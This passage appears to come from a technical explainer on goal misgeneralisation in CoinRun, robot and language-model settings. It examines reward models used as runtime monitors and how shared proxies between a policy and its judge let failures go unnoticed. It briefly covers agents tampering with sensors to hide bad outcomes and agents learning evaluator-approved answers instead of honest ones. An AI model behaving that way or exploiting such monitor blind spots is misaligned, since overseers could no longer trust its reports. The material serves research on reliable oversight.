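Here r is the reward for the step, s and s′ are the situations before and after it, and γ is again 0.999. If the critic's estimates are accurate, δ averages zero. Suppose the critic returns 9 at the permeable wall and 5 beyond it. The agent receives no reward for passing through, so δ is about −4. A drop that large would be suspicious if nothing had harmed the agent.

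The operator would then know that something was wrong, but not what the agent should have done. Following the critic would send the agent back to the wall and following the policy would let it run on, so neither would get it to the coin.

The alarm would also miss the more ordinary failure, in which the coin has moved but the wall is solid. While the agent stands at the wall, the critic keeps returning 9, so δ is only −0.009 per step.

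| Level | What the policy does | Where the critic's value is highest | Conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training level | Runs to the coin beside the wall | At the wall | No |
| Coin moved, solid wall | Generally runs past the coin to the wall | At the wall | No |
| Permeable wall | Runs through the wall | Just before the wall | Yes |

### The same ambiguity in a reward model

Langosco and colleagues trained a critic rather than a reward model, so their experiment does not show that a reward model would also have given the wall a higher score. But there is a general argument that it could have.

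Suppose a developer trains a classifier on screens from ordinary CoinRun levels, each labelled "success" or "failure". In every success the agent is touching both the coin and the wall, and in every failure it is touching neither. A rule that detects the coin and a rule that detects the wall then give the same answer on every training image. They fit the data D equally well, so P(D | rule) cancels out of Bayes' rule:

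P(wall rule | D) / P(coin rule | D) = P(wall rule) / P(coin rule)

If the learning method favours the wall over the coin by 3 to 1 at the start, it still does after 100,000 levels. Only inductive bias or a different kind of data can determine which one it learns.

Suppose the developer adds one image of the agent at the wall without the coin, labelled "failure". If 1% of labels are wrong, this label has a probability of 0.99 under the coin rule and 0.01 under the wall rule. The image would shift the odds from 3 to 1 for the wall rule to 33 to 1 for the coin rule.

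Neural networks don't follow Bayes' rule exactly, and they may need far more than one example. When Langosco and colleagues varied the position of the cheese within a region near the corner of a maze, their agents kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large. Less variety was enough in CoinRun, where Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of each level could cope with coins anywhere. Both results are for policies, and a reward model might need more or less variety.

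*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* defines this kind of ambiguity formally. A training environment is ambiguous between the intended objective U and another objective Ũ if the two have the same best policies in all the training conditions S:

for every σ in S, optimal policies for U = optimal policies for Ũ

The paper then considers a training method that could return any agent that performs optimally in training. If pursuing Ũ would score very badly under U in some new situation, the method may return an agent that pursues Ũ there. This is only a possibility, because a method with a helpful inductive bias could still find the right goal every time.

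This definition concerns optimal behaviour, but a reward model can also learn from failures. For example, a robot may succeed by carrying a cup to a shelf and letting go. In every success, the cup is on the shelf and the open gripper is at the shelf, so successes alone do not show which one matters. If the robot drops the cup on the way and reaches the shelf empty-handed, labelling that attempt a failure shows that the gripper's position is not enough. A reward model can therefore resolve some ambiguities that good demonstrations leave open, but only if the data contain failures in which the possible goals differ. A CoinRun agent that dies halfway through a level has touched neither the coin nor the wall, so its failure does not show which one is the goal.

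### Reward models that learned the wrong cause

Tien, He and colleagues showed in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) that trained reward models do make this kind of mistake. They used three simulated tasks: moving a robot arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. For each task, they trained a reward model on 52,326 pairs of attempts. A program marked the better attempt in each pair according to the true reward. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

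| | Reaching | Feeding | Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success of the policy trained on the learned reward | 10.0% | 60.3% | 1.3% |
| Success of the policy trained on the true reward | 82.7% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| Average learned reward for the first policy | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Average learned reward for the second policy | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |

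In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to give higher scores to smaller signed distances (positive in front of the mouth, negative behind it), when it should have ignored the sign. A spoon at the mouth (0 cm) correctly scored higher than one 10 cm in front (+10), but a spoon 10 cm behind (−10) scored higher still. The trained robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

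In the reaching task, fast joint movement correlated slightly with high reward in the training data. The trained arm folded up and spun, moving far faster than anything in that data. The reward model could reliably tell an ordinary folded arm from a successful reach, but it gave the spinning arm a very high score.

A robot that learned from demonstrations would have no reason to spin, so this mistake might never come up when monitoring it. But the results are relevant if a developer uses the same reward model for training and monitoring. The scratching policy failed in almost 99% of attempts, yet it scored higher on average than a policy that nearly always succeeded. An alarm threshold based on the successful policy's scores would probably have missed most of those failures.

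Missing information can also make judging harder than acting. In another version of the feeding task, Tien and colleagues removed information about the food from the inputs. A policy trained on the true reward still succeeded 99.0% of the time. But when the reward model was trained without the food information, the policy trained on that reward model succeeded only 4.0% of the time, compared with 97.3% when the information was available. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A monitor that lacked the same information would probably score such a run as a success.

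Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, designed small grid worlds to produce similar mistakes. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. Successful agents walk straight to the goal and stop there, so still water reliably indicates success in those examples. A monitor that relied on still water would be very unreliable, because the water is also still when an agent is stuck.

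Chance strongly affected which goal the reward model learned. The researchers repeated each experiment from five random starting points, and the results depended mainly on how often the model learned the wrong feature. In a grid with lava, ordinary preference learning produced an average return of 8.7 (standard deviation 12.8), so some runs did well and others badly. Choosing more informative comparisons raised the average to 17.7 and reduced the standard deviation to 2.0, although the evidence for an improvement across tasks was fairly weak.

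A reward model can learn a shortcut even when its training labels are exact. Michaud and colleagues trained reward models for Atari games on the exact rewards from expert play. Seaquest displays the new score at the same moment as it gives the reward, and the model relied mostly on that display. When the researchers hid it, the model's output became much noisier. Breakout updates its display one step after the reward, so the Breakout model could not use this shortcut. It relied mostly on the position of the ball, and hiding the score made no difference.

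### What shared errors cost

Suppose a policy fails in 10% of episodes and its judge misses 10% of those failures. Then 1% of all episodes go wrong unnoticed. Now suppose that 80% of the failures come from a proxy that the judge has also learned, so it misses all of them. It still misses 10% of the rest. The general formula is:

unnoticed failures = e × (s + (1 − s) × m)

Here e is the policy's failure rate, s is the share of failures that come from the shared proxy, and m is the judge's miss rate for other failures. With e = 0.1, s = 0.8 and m = 0.1, unnoticed failures rise to 8.2% of all episodes.

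The judge's overall accuracy does not fall nearly as dramatically. The following table assumes that it also flags 2% of successes by mistake.

| In 1,000 episodes | No shared proxy | Shared proxy behind 80% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Failures flagged | 90 of 100 | 18 of 100 |
| Failures missed | 10 | 82 |
| Successes flagged | 18 of 900 | 18 of 900 |
| Overall accuracy | 97.2% | 90.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 94% | 58% |

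An accuracy of 90% is no better than that of a judge that never raises an alarm.

Improving the judge barely helps if it still shares the agent's proxy. Even if it caught every failure that did not involve the proxy, 8% of episodes would still go wrong unnoticed. Adding a second judge with the same blind spot, but otherwise independent errors, would reduce the share of unnoticed failures from 8.2% to 8.02% of episodes. Without a shared proxy, the second judge would have reduced it from 1% to 0.1%.

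A developer can't learn s by watching the policy in training conditions, because the proxy leads to the right outcome there and the failures it will cause later don't appear. The failures that do appear are mostly lapses in skill, so a judge that catches nine in ten of them will seem likely to miss failures in only 1% of episodes.

### How a mistake becomes shared

A policy and its judge can come to share a mistake in at least four ways, and several may apply at once.

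A monitor and the policy it watches may learn from the same data. The CoinRun critic and policy both learned from levels in which the wall and the coin went together. Training the two separately on the same data may not be enough to avoid a shared error. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained a chat assistant using the average score of five reward models. About half of the assistant's answers were lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data, so people had not preferred lists. The researchers found that the reward models had similar errors, so averaging them did not remove the problem.

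A policy and its reward model may use the same features, as IMAGINE's policy and reward function did with their language encoder. Robot monitors that use a policy's internal activity also inherit any gaps in its features. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* describes one trained on OpenVLA's activity to flag steps within 15 steps of a failure. Such a monitor can warn of a failure before it is visible on camera. However, models that share features can still learn different proxies, as the CoinRun policy and critic did despite using the same image-processing network.

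A reward model and the policy it monitors may start from the same pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds, then made five reward models from each. The seed also determined which sample of text each language model learned from. When one reward model was used to pick the best of several answers, others from the same pretrained model overrated its choice, while those from different pretrained models gave it a significantly lower score.

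Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found a similar effect in reward models built on two families of language models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. They asked for the greatest thing ever in one word and compared the scores of every possible answer. A Llama-based reward model scored variations of "Freedom" highest and a Gemma-based one scored variations of "Love" highest, even though the same developer had trained both on the same preferences. The underlying language models differed in the same way in the words they were likely to produce. A policy and a judge that are both built on Gemma may therefore start with the same leaning. In the researchers' own training runs, about 100,000 comparisons mitigated the difference between Llama and Gemma, but not the difference between either of them and a third family, Qwen.

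Finally, the policy and the reward model may get their labels from the same source. For example, a policy that writes code may earn a reward whenever the code passes a set of automatic tests. If the tests omit certain inputs, some wrong programs will pass. A reward model trained on the test results will learn to approve those programs too, even if it uses different features and starts from a different pretrained model.

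*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves a limit on what a monitor can learn from such a record. It compares a world in which every approved answer is correct with one in which some approved answers are wrong. The automatic checker gives the same labels in both, so the policy trains identically and leaves the same record. A monitor that uses only this record must therefore raise an alarm equally often in both. Its detection rate equals its false alarm rate, which would give it a balanced accuracy of 50%.

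Knowing that some approved answers are wrong does not reveal which ones. Moya and colleagues show that, for any monitor and any approved answer, some assignment of correct and incorrect answers is consistent with the record and makes the monitor misjudge that answer at least half the time. This limit does not apply to a monitor that has more than the record, such as a person's verdict on a sample of programs or its own information about what the code should do.

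Mistaken labels can also shape the policy directly. According to *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, if an evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every sufficiently capable agent will, under the paper's assumptions, give the answers the evaluator would approve instead of honest ones. Random mistakes are less dangerous because the agent cannot predict them. A judge trained by the same evaluator would approve the answers the agent had learned to give.

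### What a test on held-out data can show

Developers usually test a reward model on examples from the same source as its training data but not used in training. Such a test can show whether the model has memorised its training examples or is too small for the task. It can also measure how often the model flags successes as failures and how often it misses familiar kinds of failure, as long as conditions stay the same.

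A held-out test can't show whether the model detects the coin or the wall if the two also coincide in the held-out levels. A larger test helps only if the source of those levels sometimes separates them. If 10,000 independent held-out successes contain no case of the coin away from the wall, a developer can be 95% confident that such cases make up less than about 0.03% of successes from that source. That bound doesn't apply to deployment, where someone may have moved every coin.

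*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes this as a general problem, with examples from medical imaging, language processing and health records. The same training process can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave very differently in deployment. Eisenstein and colleagues tested a set of 25 reward models for summaries and found an average accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. Yet when two of these models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose different summaries more than half the time.

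Higher validation accuracy does not necessarily mean a better reward, either. Tien and colleagues found that some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than models trained on less data that had 98.5% accuracy.

A more informative test uses situations that distinguish between the possible goals. Michaud and colleagues exposed their grid-world reward model's mistake by removing the goal block or adding another. They knew what to edit because they had first measured which pixels the model was sensitive to. A developer who doesn't suspect the right proxy could easily build a test in which that proxy still matches the intended goal.

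Checking a random sample of deployment episodes does not require guessing the proxy in advance. The sample should include episodes the monitor did not flag, and the person checking them should not rely on the monitor's score. In the 1,000-episode example, the judge with the shared proxy leaves 964 episodes unflagged, of which 82 are failures. Checking 50 of the unflagged episodes at random would uncover about four failures on average, compared with about 0.6 for the judge without a shared proxy.

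## Keeping several reward hypotheses in CoinRun

The goals "reach the wall" and "get the coin" fit ordinary CoinRun levels equally well, so a reward model trained on those levels may learn either. A developer could instead train two reward models that both fit the training levels but score new levels differently. Each would be a hypothesis about the goal, and a person could choose between them after seeing where their scores differ. Armstrong and colleagues tried this in CoinRun with ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation).

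### Training two models to disagree

The 2023 CoinRun paper calls ACE proprietary and does not explain how it trains the two hypotheses. DivDis, a similar method that Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) published in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, shows how such training can work. In one of their tests, every labelled photograph showed either a waterbird against water or a landbird against land, so a classifier could get every label right from the background alone. The unlabelled photographs also included birds in the other setting. DivDis works as follows:

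1. A shared network converts each photograph into features. Two small classifiers, called heads, each use those features to label the bird.
2. On the labelled photographs, training pushes both heads towards the correct answer. A head can satisfy this by recognising either the bird or the background.
3. On the unlabelled photographs, training pushes the heads' answers towards statistical independence, so that one head's answer gives no information about the other's.
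4. An optional penalty keeps each head's overall mix of answers close to an expected mix. Otherwise, a head could satisfy the third step by giving every unlabelled photograph the same label.
5. A person labels the photographs on which the heads differ most, and the developer keeps the head that gets more of them right.

The third step minimises the mutual information between the answers a and b of the two heads:

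MI = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

If each head predicts "waterbird" half the time, the mutual information between their predictions is log 2, or 0.69, when they always agree and 0 when their predictions are independent. It is also 0.69 when they always disagree, which is useful because a head that reverses the other's predictions relies on the same feature.

An ordinary ensemble, whose members are trained separately and are not pushed to disagree, did badly on the bird task. Lee and colleagues measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. An ordinary ensemble of two models scored 34.8%, and using extra labels to choose between the models raised this only to 36.0%. DivDis scored 82.4%. Both ordinary models had probably learned the background, so neither was a good choice. *Agree to Disagree* (2022), which introduces the related method D-BAT, also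 reports that models trained without enforced disagreement used only the simplest feature.

### The CoinRun experiment

ACE first learned from ordinary levels which situations earned a reward. Each example contained the last two screen images and a shaded bar encoding the agent's action. The agent then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, mostly moving right, and recorded the first 50 steps of each without reward information.

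From these recordings, ACE produced two reward functions, one corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin. A person could choose between them by looking at two images, each scoring highly under one function. The researchers then trained the agent for 100,000 steps in the new levels, using the coin function's estimates as the reward. They also trained a "prudent" agent on the average of the two functions, which required no human choice. The table shows how often each agent got the coin in 50,000 test levels.

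| Agent | Coin collected |
|---|---|
| Simple program that keeps moving right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both hypotheses | 65.42% |
| ACE, coin hypothesis chosen by a person | 71.70% |

With so many test levels, chance differences between levels can't explain the gaps. But the ACE agents had practised in levels with misplaced coins and the standard agent had not. Armstrong and colleagues did not retrain an agent on the wrong hypothesis for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from practice alone. They do show the ACE agent turning back for a coin in a level where the standard agent stayed at the wall, which suggests the new reward made a difference. The best agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels, and they do not report how many of those failures came from mistakes in the reward function.

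The researchers also had a commercial interest in the result. Two of the five, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, cofounded Aligned AI, the company behind ACE, as Kahn (2023) reported in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it’s achieved a major breakthrough in AI*.

A version of the algorithm is now public, with a patent pending. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) describe it in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, a study partly funded by Aligned AI. For each unlabelled example, ACE calculates the probability that the first head answers "no" and the second "yes":

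P(no, yes) = (1 − p₁) × p₂

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two heads give to "yes". ACE selects the k examples with the highest values and trains the heads to disagree more confidently on them. It does the same for "yes" and "no", and leaves the rest alone. The developer sets k by estimating the smallest share of examples on which the two hypotheses should differ.

This selectiveness should suit CoinRun, where most moments show the agent running and count as failures under both hypotheses. The 50 recordings contained at most about 2,500 moments. If touching a coin ended the episode, at most 50 moments (2%) could show a success under the coin hypothesis. Daniels and colleagues did not test the published version of ACE on CoinRun. On six image and text datasets, it did better than DivDis and D-BAT when the true hypotheses differed on 10% of the unlabelled examples and the developer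 had assumed at least 10%. It did poorly when the developer assumed at least 50% and the true share was lower.

### Disagreement as an alarm

Armstrong and colleagues used the two hypotheses to retrain the agent but never tested them as an alarm. An alarm could compare the two scores throughout an episode and alert an operator when they differ by more than, say, 0.5.

Suppose the coin is on a ledge in the middle of a level. The agent jumps over the coin at step 60, and both scores stay near 0 because the agent has reached neither the coin nor the wall. When it reaches the wall at step 110, the wall hypothesis gives 0.95 and the coin hypothesis gives 0.05, so the alarm goes off. The operator sees the agent at the wall with the coin behind it and marks the episode as a failure, which favours the coin hypothesis.

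The same alarm would go off if the agent collected the coin, because the coin hypothesis would then give a high score and the wall hypothesis a low one. Disagreement therefore shows that the goal is ambiguous in this episode, but not whether the agent failed. The next table assumes that both hypotheses score perfectly and that a person has chosen the coin hypothesis.

| What happened | Wall score | Coin score | Disagreement alarm | Coin hypothesis alone |
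|---|---|---|---|---|
| Got a coin beside the wall | High | High | Silent | Silent |
| Ran past the coin to the wall | High | Low | Alarm | Alarm |
| Got a coin in mid-level | Low | High | False alarm | Silent |
| Died before reaching either | Low | Low | Missed failure | Alarm |

Suppose the agent plays 100 levels with the coin well away from the wall. It gets the coin in 59, runs past it to the wall in 35 and dies in 6. The disagreement alarm would flag 35 of the 41 failures and all 59 successes, for a balanced accuracy of 43%, which is worse than guessing. The coin hypothesis alone would flag exactly the 41 failures. Disagreement is useful here for finding the one question to ask, and the monitor should then switch to the hypothesis that the answer supports.

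In some tasks, disagreement between the hypotheses reveals a failure. Daniels and colleagues tested ACE on measurement tampering, where an agent may interfere with sensors to hide a bad outcome. One hypothesis was that the outcome was good, and the other was that all the sensors reported a good outcome. In these tasks, tampering never occurred when the outcome was good, so any disagreement meant that the outcome was bad. This identified the intended hypothesis without a human having to choose it.

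The researchers scored each method by the probability that it rated a random real success above a random fake. The best method, which looked for evidence of tampering, scored 0.985 on a task about a diamond in a vault and 0.961 on a task with generated stories. ACE came within 0.01 of it on the diamond task. On the stories, ACE clearly beat the baseline methods but scored below the best method. Unlike the best method, ACE did not use the individual sensor readings from cases where tampering was possible. These tests are closer to monitoring than the CoinRun experiment is, but their data contained equal numbers of real and fake successes, which would be unusual in deployment.

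### When neither hypothesis is right

A person can choose the coin hypothesis only if training has produced it. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) studied when DivDis and D-BAT find the intended rule, assuming that a perfect judge then picks the best of the rules they produce.

The accuracy of DivDis and D-BAT depended heavily on the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues combined pictures of digits with pictures of cars and trucks, so that the digit and the vehicle always matched in the labelled examples. DivDis did best when the two were unrelated in the unlabelled examples, and D-BAT did best when they never matched. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the unlabelled data differed from these conditions. If the digit and vehicle always match in the unlabelled data too, no method can use those data to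 separate them, and accuracy should fall to chance. Similarly, 50 CoinRun recordings with every coin beside the wall would not have helped ACE.

Adding hypotheses didn't solve the problem. With a suboptimal pretrained network, D-BAT scored 57.1% on the worst group of bird photographs, whether it learned two, three, four or five hypotheses. Using the best network instead of the second best raised accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points. Benoit and colleagues also prove that, for n unlabelled examples with yes-or-no labels, there can be 2n − 1 hypotheses that fit the training data and differ from each other on at least half the examples, yet none is right more than half the time. Disagreement alone therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate hypothesis, and the learning method also needs a bias towards sensible rules.

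Even a pair that includes the right hypothesis may become inadequate after another change. If a later version of CoinRun adds worthless yellow gems, the chosen hypothesis might turn out to be "touch something yellow". When the agent grabbed a gem mid-level, the wall hypothesis would give a low score and the two scores would differ, but the operator would already have rejected the wall hypothesis. The developer would need new recordings and a new pair of hypotheses.

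Hypotheses may also disagree about irrelevant features, as Daniels and colleagues acknowledge. For example, one coin detector might fail against a dark background. If this caused disagreement in 5% of 10,000 daily episodes, an operator would have 500 alerts to check each day. The operator might learn which detector was right in each episode but nothing new about the goal. The operator could first review a few examples of each kind of disagreement, since these may be enough to resolve the other alerts of that kind.

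### Training levels that separate the goals

A developer who can change the training levels can reduce goal misgeneralisation more directly by placing the coin randomly in some of them. Langosco and colleagues found that doing this in 2% of CoinRun levels greatly reduced the problem, and larger shares helped more. In a set of 100,000 levels, that is 2,000. These levels gave the agent the true reward, which ACE's 50 recordings did not.

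The share of levels that must separate the two goals varies between tasks. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, ordinary training needed about 10% in both the corner maze and a game with keys and chests, but only about 1% in a maze where the cheese usually lay on a dish. The paper explains why a small share may not be enough. If the best possible score in any level is 1, and a share α of levels separates the two goals, always pursuing the proxy lowers the average score by at most α. A training method that stops within ε of the best average score can therefore still return a policy with the wrong goal if α ≤ ε.

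The paper proposes training more often on levels with high regret, the gap between the best possible score and the agent's actual score. For an agent that always runs to the corner, regret is zero when the cheese is there and high when it is elsewhere, so training includes more levels with the cheese elsewhere. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods worked when only 1% of levels separated the goals. The most powerful version worked in all three tasks at every non-zero share of such levels tested, down to 0.001%, but it used an exact calculation of the best possible score. With estimated scores, the same method did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests.

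All these methods assume that the reward is reliable in the unusual levels. If the reward came from a model that had learned "reach the corner", an agent in the corner would appear to have no regret, and the methods would not favour the levels that expose the mistake.

### Feedback from a language model

A language model can provide information that is missing from the training levels. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo examples of an agent's behaviour and a description of its task, in which a mouse had to reach cheese in a maze. In 80% of queries, the response identified the cheese and its location as indistinguishable in training.

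The researchers then recorded 158 episodes with the cheese placed anywhere in the maze. GPT-4 chose the better episode in each of 1,800 pairs. It tended to favour the second episode, so the researchers asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the answers. They trained a reward model on these preferences and used it for the last third of the agent's training, which took place in the original mazes.

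They repeated this with ten sizes of the corner region where the cheese could appear in training. The new reward improved performance in fully random mazes for seven of them. It made no difference at size 1. The cheese was always in the corner during that training, so even a perfect reward for reaching the cheese would also have rewarded reaching the corner. A monitor would not have this problem, because it could apply the reward model directly to mazes with the cheese elsewhere.

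The reward model itself might miss many failures, though. Its clear preferences between two episodes agreed with GPT-4's at least 95% of the time, but it identified only about half of GPT-4's clear preferences.

GPT-4 also judged episodes directly. It correctly determined whether the mouse had reached the cheese in 77% of 100 examples, although it could solve only 10% of 50 mazes itself. The mouse reached the cheese in half of the 100 examples, so 77% is also the balanced accuracy. GPT-4 judged from text that marked the cheese on a map and listed the mouse's path as coordinates. A CoinRun monitor would first have to find the coin in the screen images.

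## A reward model that decides when a robot needs help

A kitchen robot has no text map like the one GPT-4 used to judge the maze mouse, so its reward model has to work from camera images. In *Reward-DAgger*, Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026) used an existing model of this kind, Robometer-4B, as a runtime monitor without further training.

The method extends DAgger, a form of imitation learning in which an expert corrects a policy in the situations the policy reaches. The robot works alone until an alarm goes off. An expert then takes over for the rest of the episode, and the researchers retrain the policy on the expert's corrections. The reward model only decides when to call for help. The policy never trains on the reward model's scores, so training doesn't reward behaviour that fools the monitor.

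### From video to a progress score

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, built their reward model from a vision-language model with about 4 billion parameters. Its input is the written instruction and a sample of frames from the episode so far, always including the first and the latest. After each frame, a small added network divides its confidence among ten ranges of progress between 0 and 1. The progress score φ is the average of the ranges' midpoints, weighted by confidence:

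φ = Σ zᵢ pᵢ

Here zᵢ is the midpoint of range i and pᵢ is the probability the network assigns to that range. If the network assigns 0.7 to the range centred on 0.45 and 0.3 to the range centred on 0.55, the score is 0.48.

The training data contain more than a million recordings from 21 types of robot and from people. In a successful demonstration, the target score is the share of the recording that has passed, so frame 50 of 100 has a target of 0.5. Most failed attempts have no target scores, so the model learns from them by picking the better of two videos for the same instruction.

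Two other kinds of training example are especially useful for monitoring. The researchers played parts of successful videos backwards, with falling targets, to imitate a robot undoing its work. They also paired videos with instructions for a different task and set the target to 0 throughout. On new recordings, some from types of robot missing from the training data, successes ended with a score 0.32 higher than failures on average. This gap shrank to 0.15 when the model was trained without the reversed videos, and to 0.26 when it was trained without the mismatched instructions.

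Liang and colleagues also tested Robometer as a failure detector on 100 attempts at seven tasks in new scenes. Its average F1 was 0.81, compared with 0.74 for the next best model. These scores seem to treat successes as the positive class, because another model flagged most attempts as failures and scored only 0.16. Seventy of the attempts had failed, so flagging every attempt would have scored about 0.82 if failures were the positive class.

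### Two alarm rules

Li and colleagues' alarm depends on the trend in the score rather than its level. They measure the trend with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the scores by size with their order in time. If no two scores are equal:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of scores in the window, and d is the difference between a score's rank and its position in time. The correlation is 1 if the score rises at every step, −1 if it falls at every step, and near 0 if it has no trend. The alarm goes off if either of these rules applies:

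- **Drop:** over the last 75 scores, ρ is below −0.9 and the latest score is at least 0.05 below the highest.
- **Stall:** over the last 225 scores, ρ is below 0.

In the simulated tests, the windows last 3.75 and 11.25 seconds, and neither rule can apply until its window is full. The table shows how the rules would work on three invented runs, with the windows shortened to five and ten scores.

| Run | Scores | ρ, last five | Fall from highest of last five | ρ, all ten | Alarm |
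|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup slips from the gripper | 0.10, 0.18, 0.27, 0.35, 0.44, 0.52, 0.45, 0.36, 0.28, 0.22 | −1.0 | 0.30 | 0.39 | Drop |
| Gripper keeps missing the cup | 0.24, 0.27, 0.22, 0.28, 0.25, 0.21, 0.29, 0.23, 0.26, 0.20 | −0.3 | 0.09 | −0.24 | Stall |
| Steady progress | 0.08, 0.17, 0.25, 0.36, 0.44, 0.55, 0.63, 0.74, 0.85, 0.93 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | None |

In the first run, the score peaks at the sixth step. At the ninth step, the last five scores still include one from before the peak, so ρ is only −0.7. The alarm goes off one step later, when the last five scores form a steady decline.

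If darker lighting lowered every score by 0.5, a fixed threshold would need adjusting. Both rules would work as before because they use the trend, and the shift would change neither the order of the scores nor the size of a fall.

But rank correlation also ignores how fast the score rises. If a robot's score rose steadily from 0.20 to 0.21 over the window, the correlation would be 1 and the stall rule would not apply. The drop rule can also miss an abrupt fall. If the score stayed at 0.6 for half the window, then fell to 0.3 in a single step and stayed there, ρ would be −0.87, just short of the threshold. The alarm would then sound only once the stall rule applied.

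### How well the rules detected failures

Li and colleagues tested the alarm on four tasks from LIBERO-10, a set of long simulated robot tasks. They ran a policy 200 times on each task, using 50 runs to train rival monitors and the other 150 for evaluation. They chose from 3,600 combinations of window lengths and thresholds, and always measured performance on runs they had not used to make the choice. The best balanced accuracy was at least 0.96 on every task, higher than that of any of the five rivals. Three of the rivals used the policy's uncertainty or estimates of risk, one used its internal features, and one detected unusual observations.

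The comparison favoured the reward model in some ways. The reward model had five adjustable settings, while the researchers varied only one for each competing method. Robometer's training data also included recordings from LIBERO, so LIBERO's simulated scenes probably resembled scenes in the training data.

Balanced accuracy also means little here without the timing of the alarms. A successful run ends when the task is done, while a failed one can continue until the time limit. A timer set to go off after the longest successful run would therefore catch nearly every failure without a false alarm, but late. The researchers therefore measured how early each monitor could reach a given balanced accuracy. On one task, the two rules together reached 0.85 with an average alarm time of 21% of the time limit, compared with 31% for the stall rule alone and 34% for the drop rule alone. On three of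 the four tasks, the drop rule alone never reached a balanced accuracy of 0.95.

### Using the same settings on new tasks

Choosing settings separately for each task requires labelled successes and failures from that task. To avoid this, Li and colleagues looked for a single combination of settings. They considered those that came within 2 percentage points of the best balanced accuracy on each of four simulated tasks, and chose the one with the earliest alarms. This gave the window lengths and thresholds listed above.

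They then tried these settings on two other simulated tasks. Compared with settings chosen for each task, balanced accuracy was 1.3 points lower on the first and 0.4 points higher on the second. If each missed failure is counted as an alarm at the 40-second time limit, the average alarm came about 14 seconds into the first task and 16 seconds into the second.

The settings transferred less reliably when the researchers used fewer tasks to choose them. One combination chosen on three tasks lost 11 points on a new task. Settings chosen on a single task lost between 1.6 and 7.7 points on average, depending on how much accuracy the researchers would trade for speed.

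### Results on a real robot

The researchers used the same settings on a real robot arm, with a person as the expert. The table shows how often the policy succeeded without help in 20 runs, before any corrections and after two rounds of retraining. With ThriftyDAgger and Diff-DAgger, the robot requests help based on estimates of novelty, risk or uncertainty.

| Task | Before | Reward-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
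|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack one block on another | 65% | 80% | 55% | 70% |
| Put a marker in a cup | 20% | 40% | 25% | 40% |
| Move bread from a toaster to a bowl | 35% | 45% | 50% | 30% |
| Take a towel and a screwdriver out of a basket | 75% | 90% | 80% | 80% |

Reward-DAgger improved the policy on all four tasks. However, each run counts for 5 percentage points, so several of the differences between methods amount to one or two runs.

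Li and colleagues also measured the return on human effort:

return = share of runs that succeed, with help if needed / (1 + share of runs in which the alarm goes off)

They calculated the return from the same 20 runs, with a person judging whether an expert could still have rescued the task when the alarm went off, so we can work out from the published figures how many alarms were false on some tasks. For the bread task after the second round, the return was 0.645. With 20 runs, this is possible only if every run could succeed and the alarm went off in 11 of them. The policy had failed in 11 runs, so the alarm caught every failure and was never false.

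For the basket task before retraining, the return was 0.588, which means every run could succeed and the alarm went off in 14 runs. The policy had failed in only 5 runs, so the other 9 alarms came in runs it completed by itself. This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' statement that the alarm rarely went off during successful behaviour. A monitor that never raised an alarm would have had a higher return, 0.75.

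The basket task was also the only one of the four without a close match in Robometer's training data, so the false alarms may have occurred because the reward model is less reliable under distribution shift. But moving two objects in sequence could also produce pauses that look like stalls.

The rules can work with other reward models. When the researchers replaced Robometer with RynnValue-4B and chose new settings for it, its balanced accuracy on two simulated tasks was second only to Robometer's. On the real robot, they kept the settings chosen for Robometer. After two rounds with RynnValue-4B, the policy stacked the blocks in 70% of runs, compared with 80% with Robometer, and put the marker in the cup in 25%, compared with 40%.

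### What other monitors need and what they can notice

*SAFE* (2025) trains a small network to monitor a policy's internal features, using labelled successes and failures from several tasks. On new tasks in two simulated settings, the better version of the monitor scored a random failed run higher than a random successful one about 78% of the time, compared with 62% for the best score based on the policy's output probabilities. The monitor can catch some silent failures, as in two examples where it raised an alarm when a robot missed its grasp but carried on with the placing motion. However, it can't tell the right object from the wrong one if the policy's features don't distinguish them.

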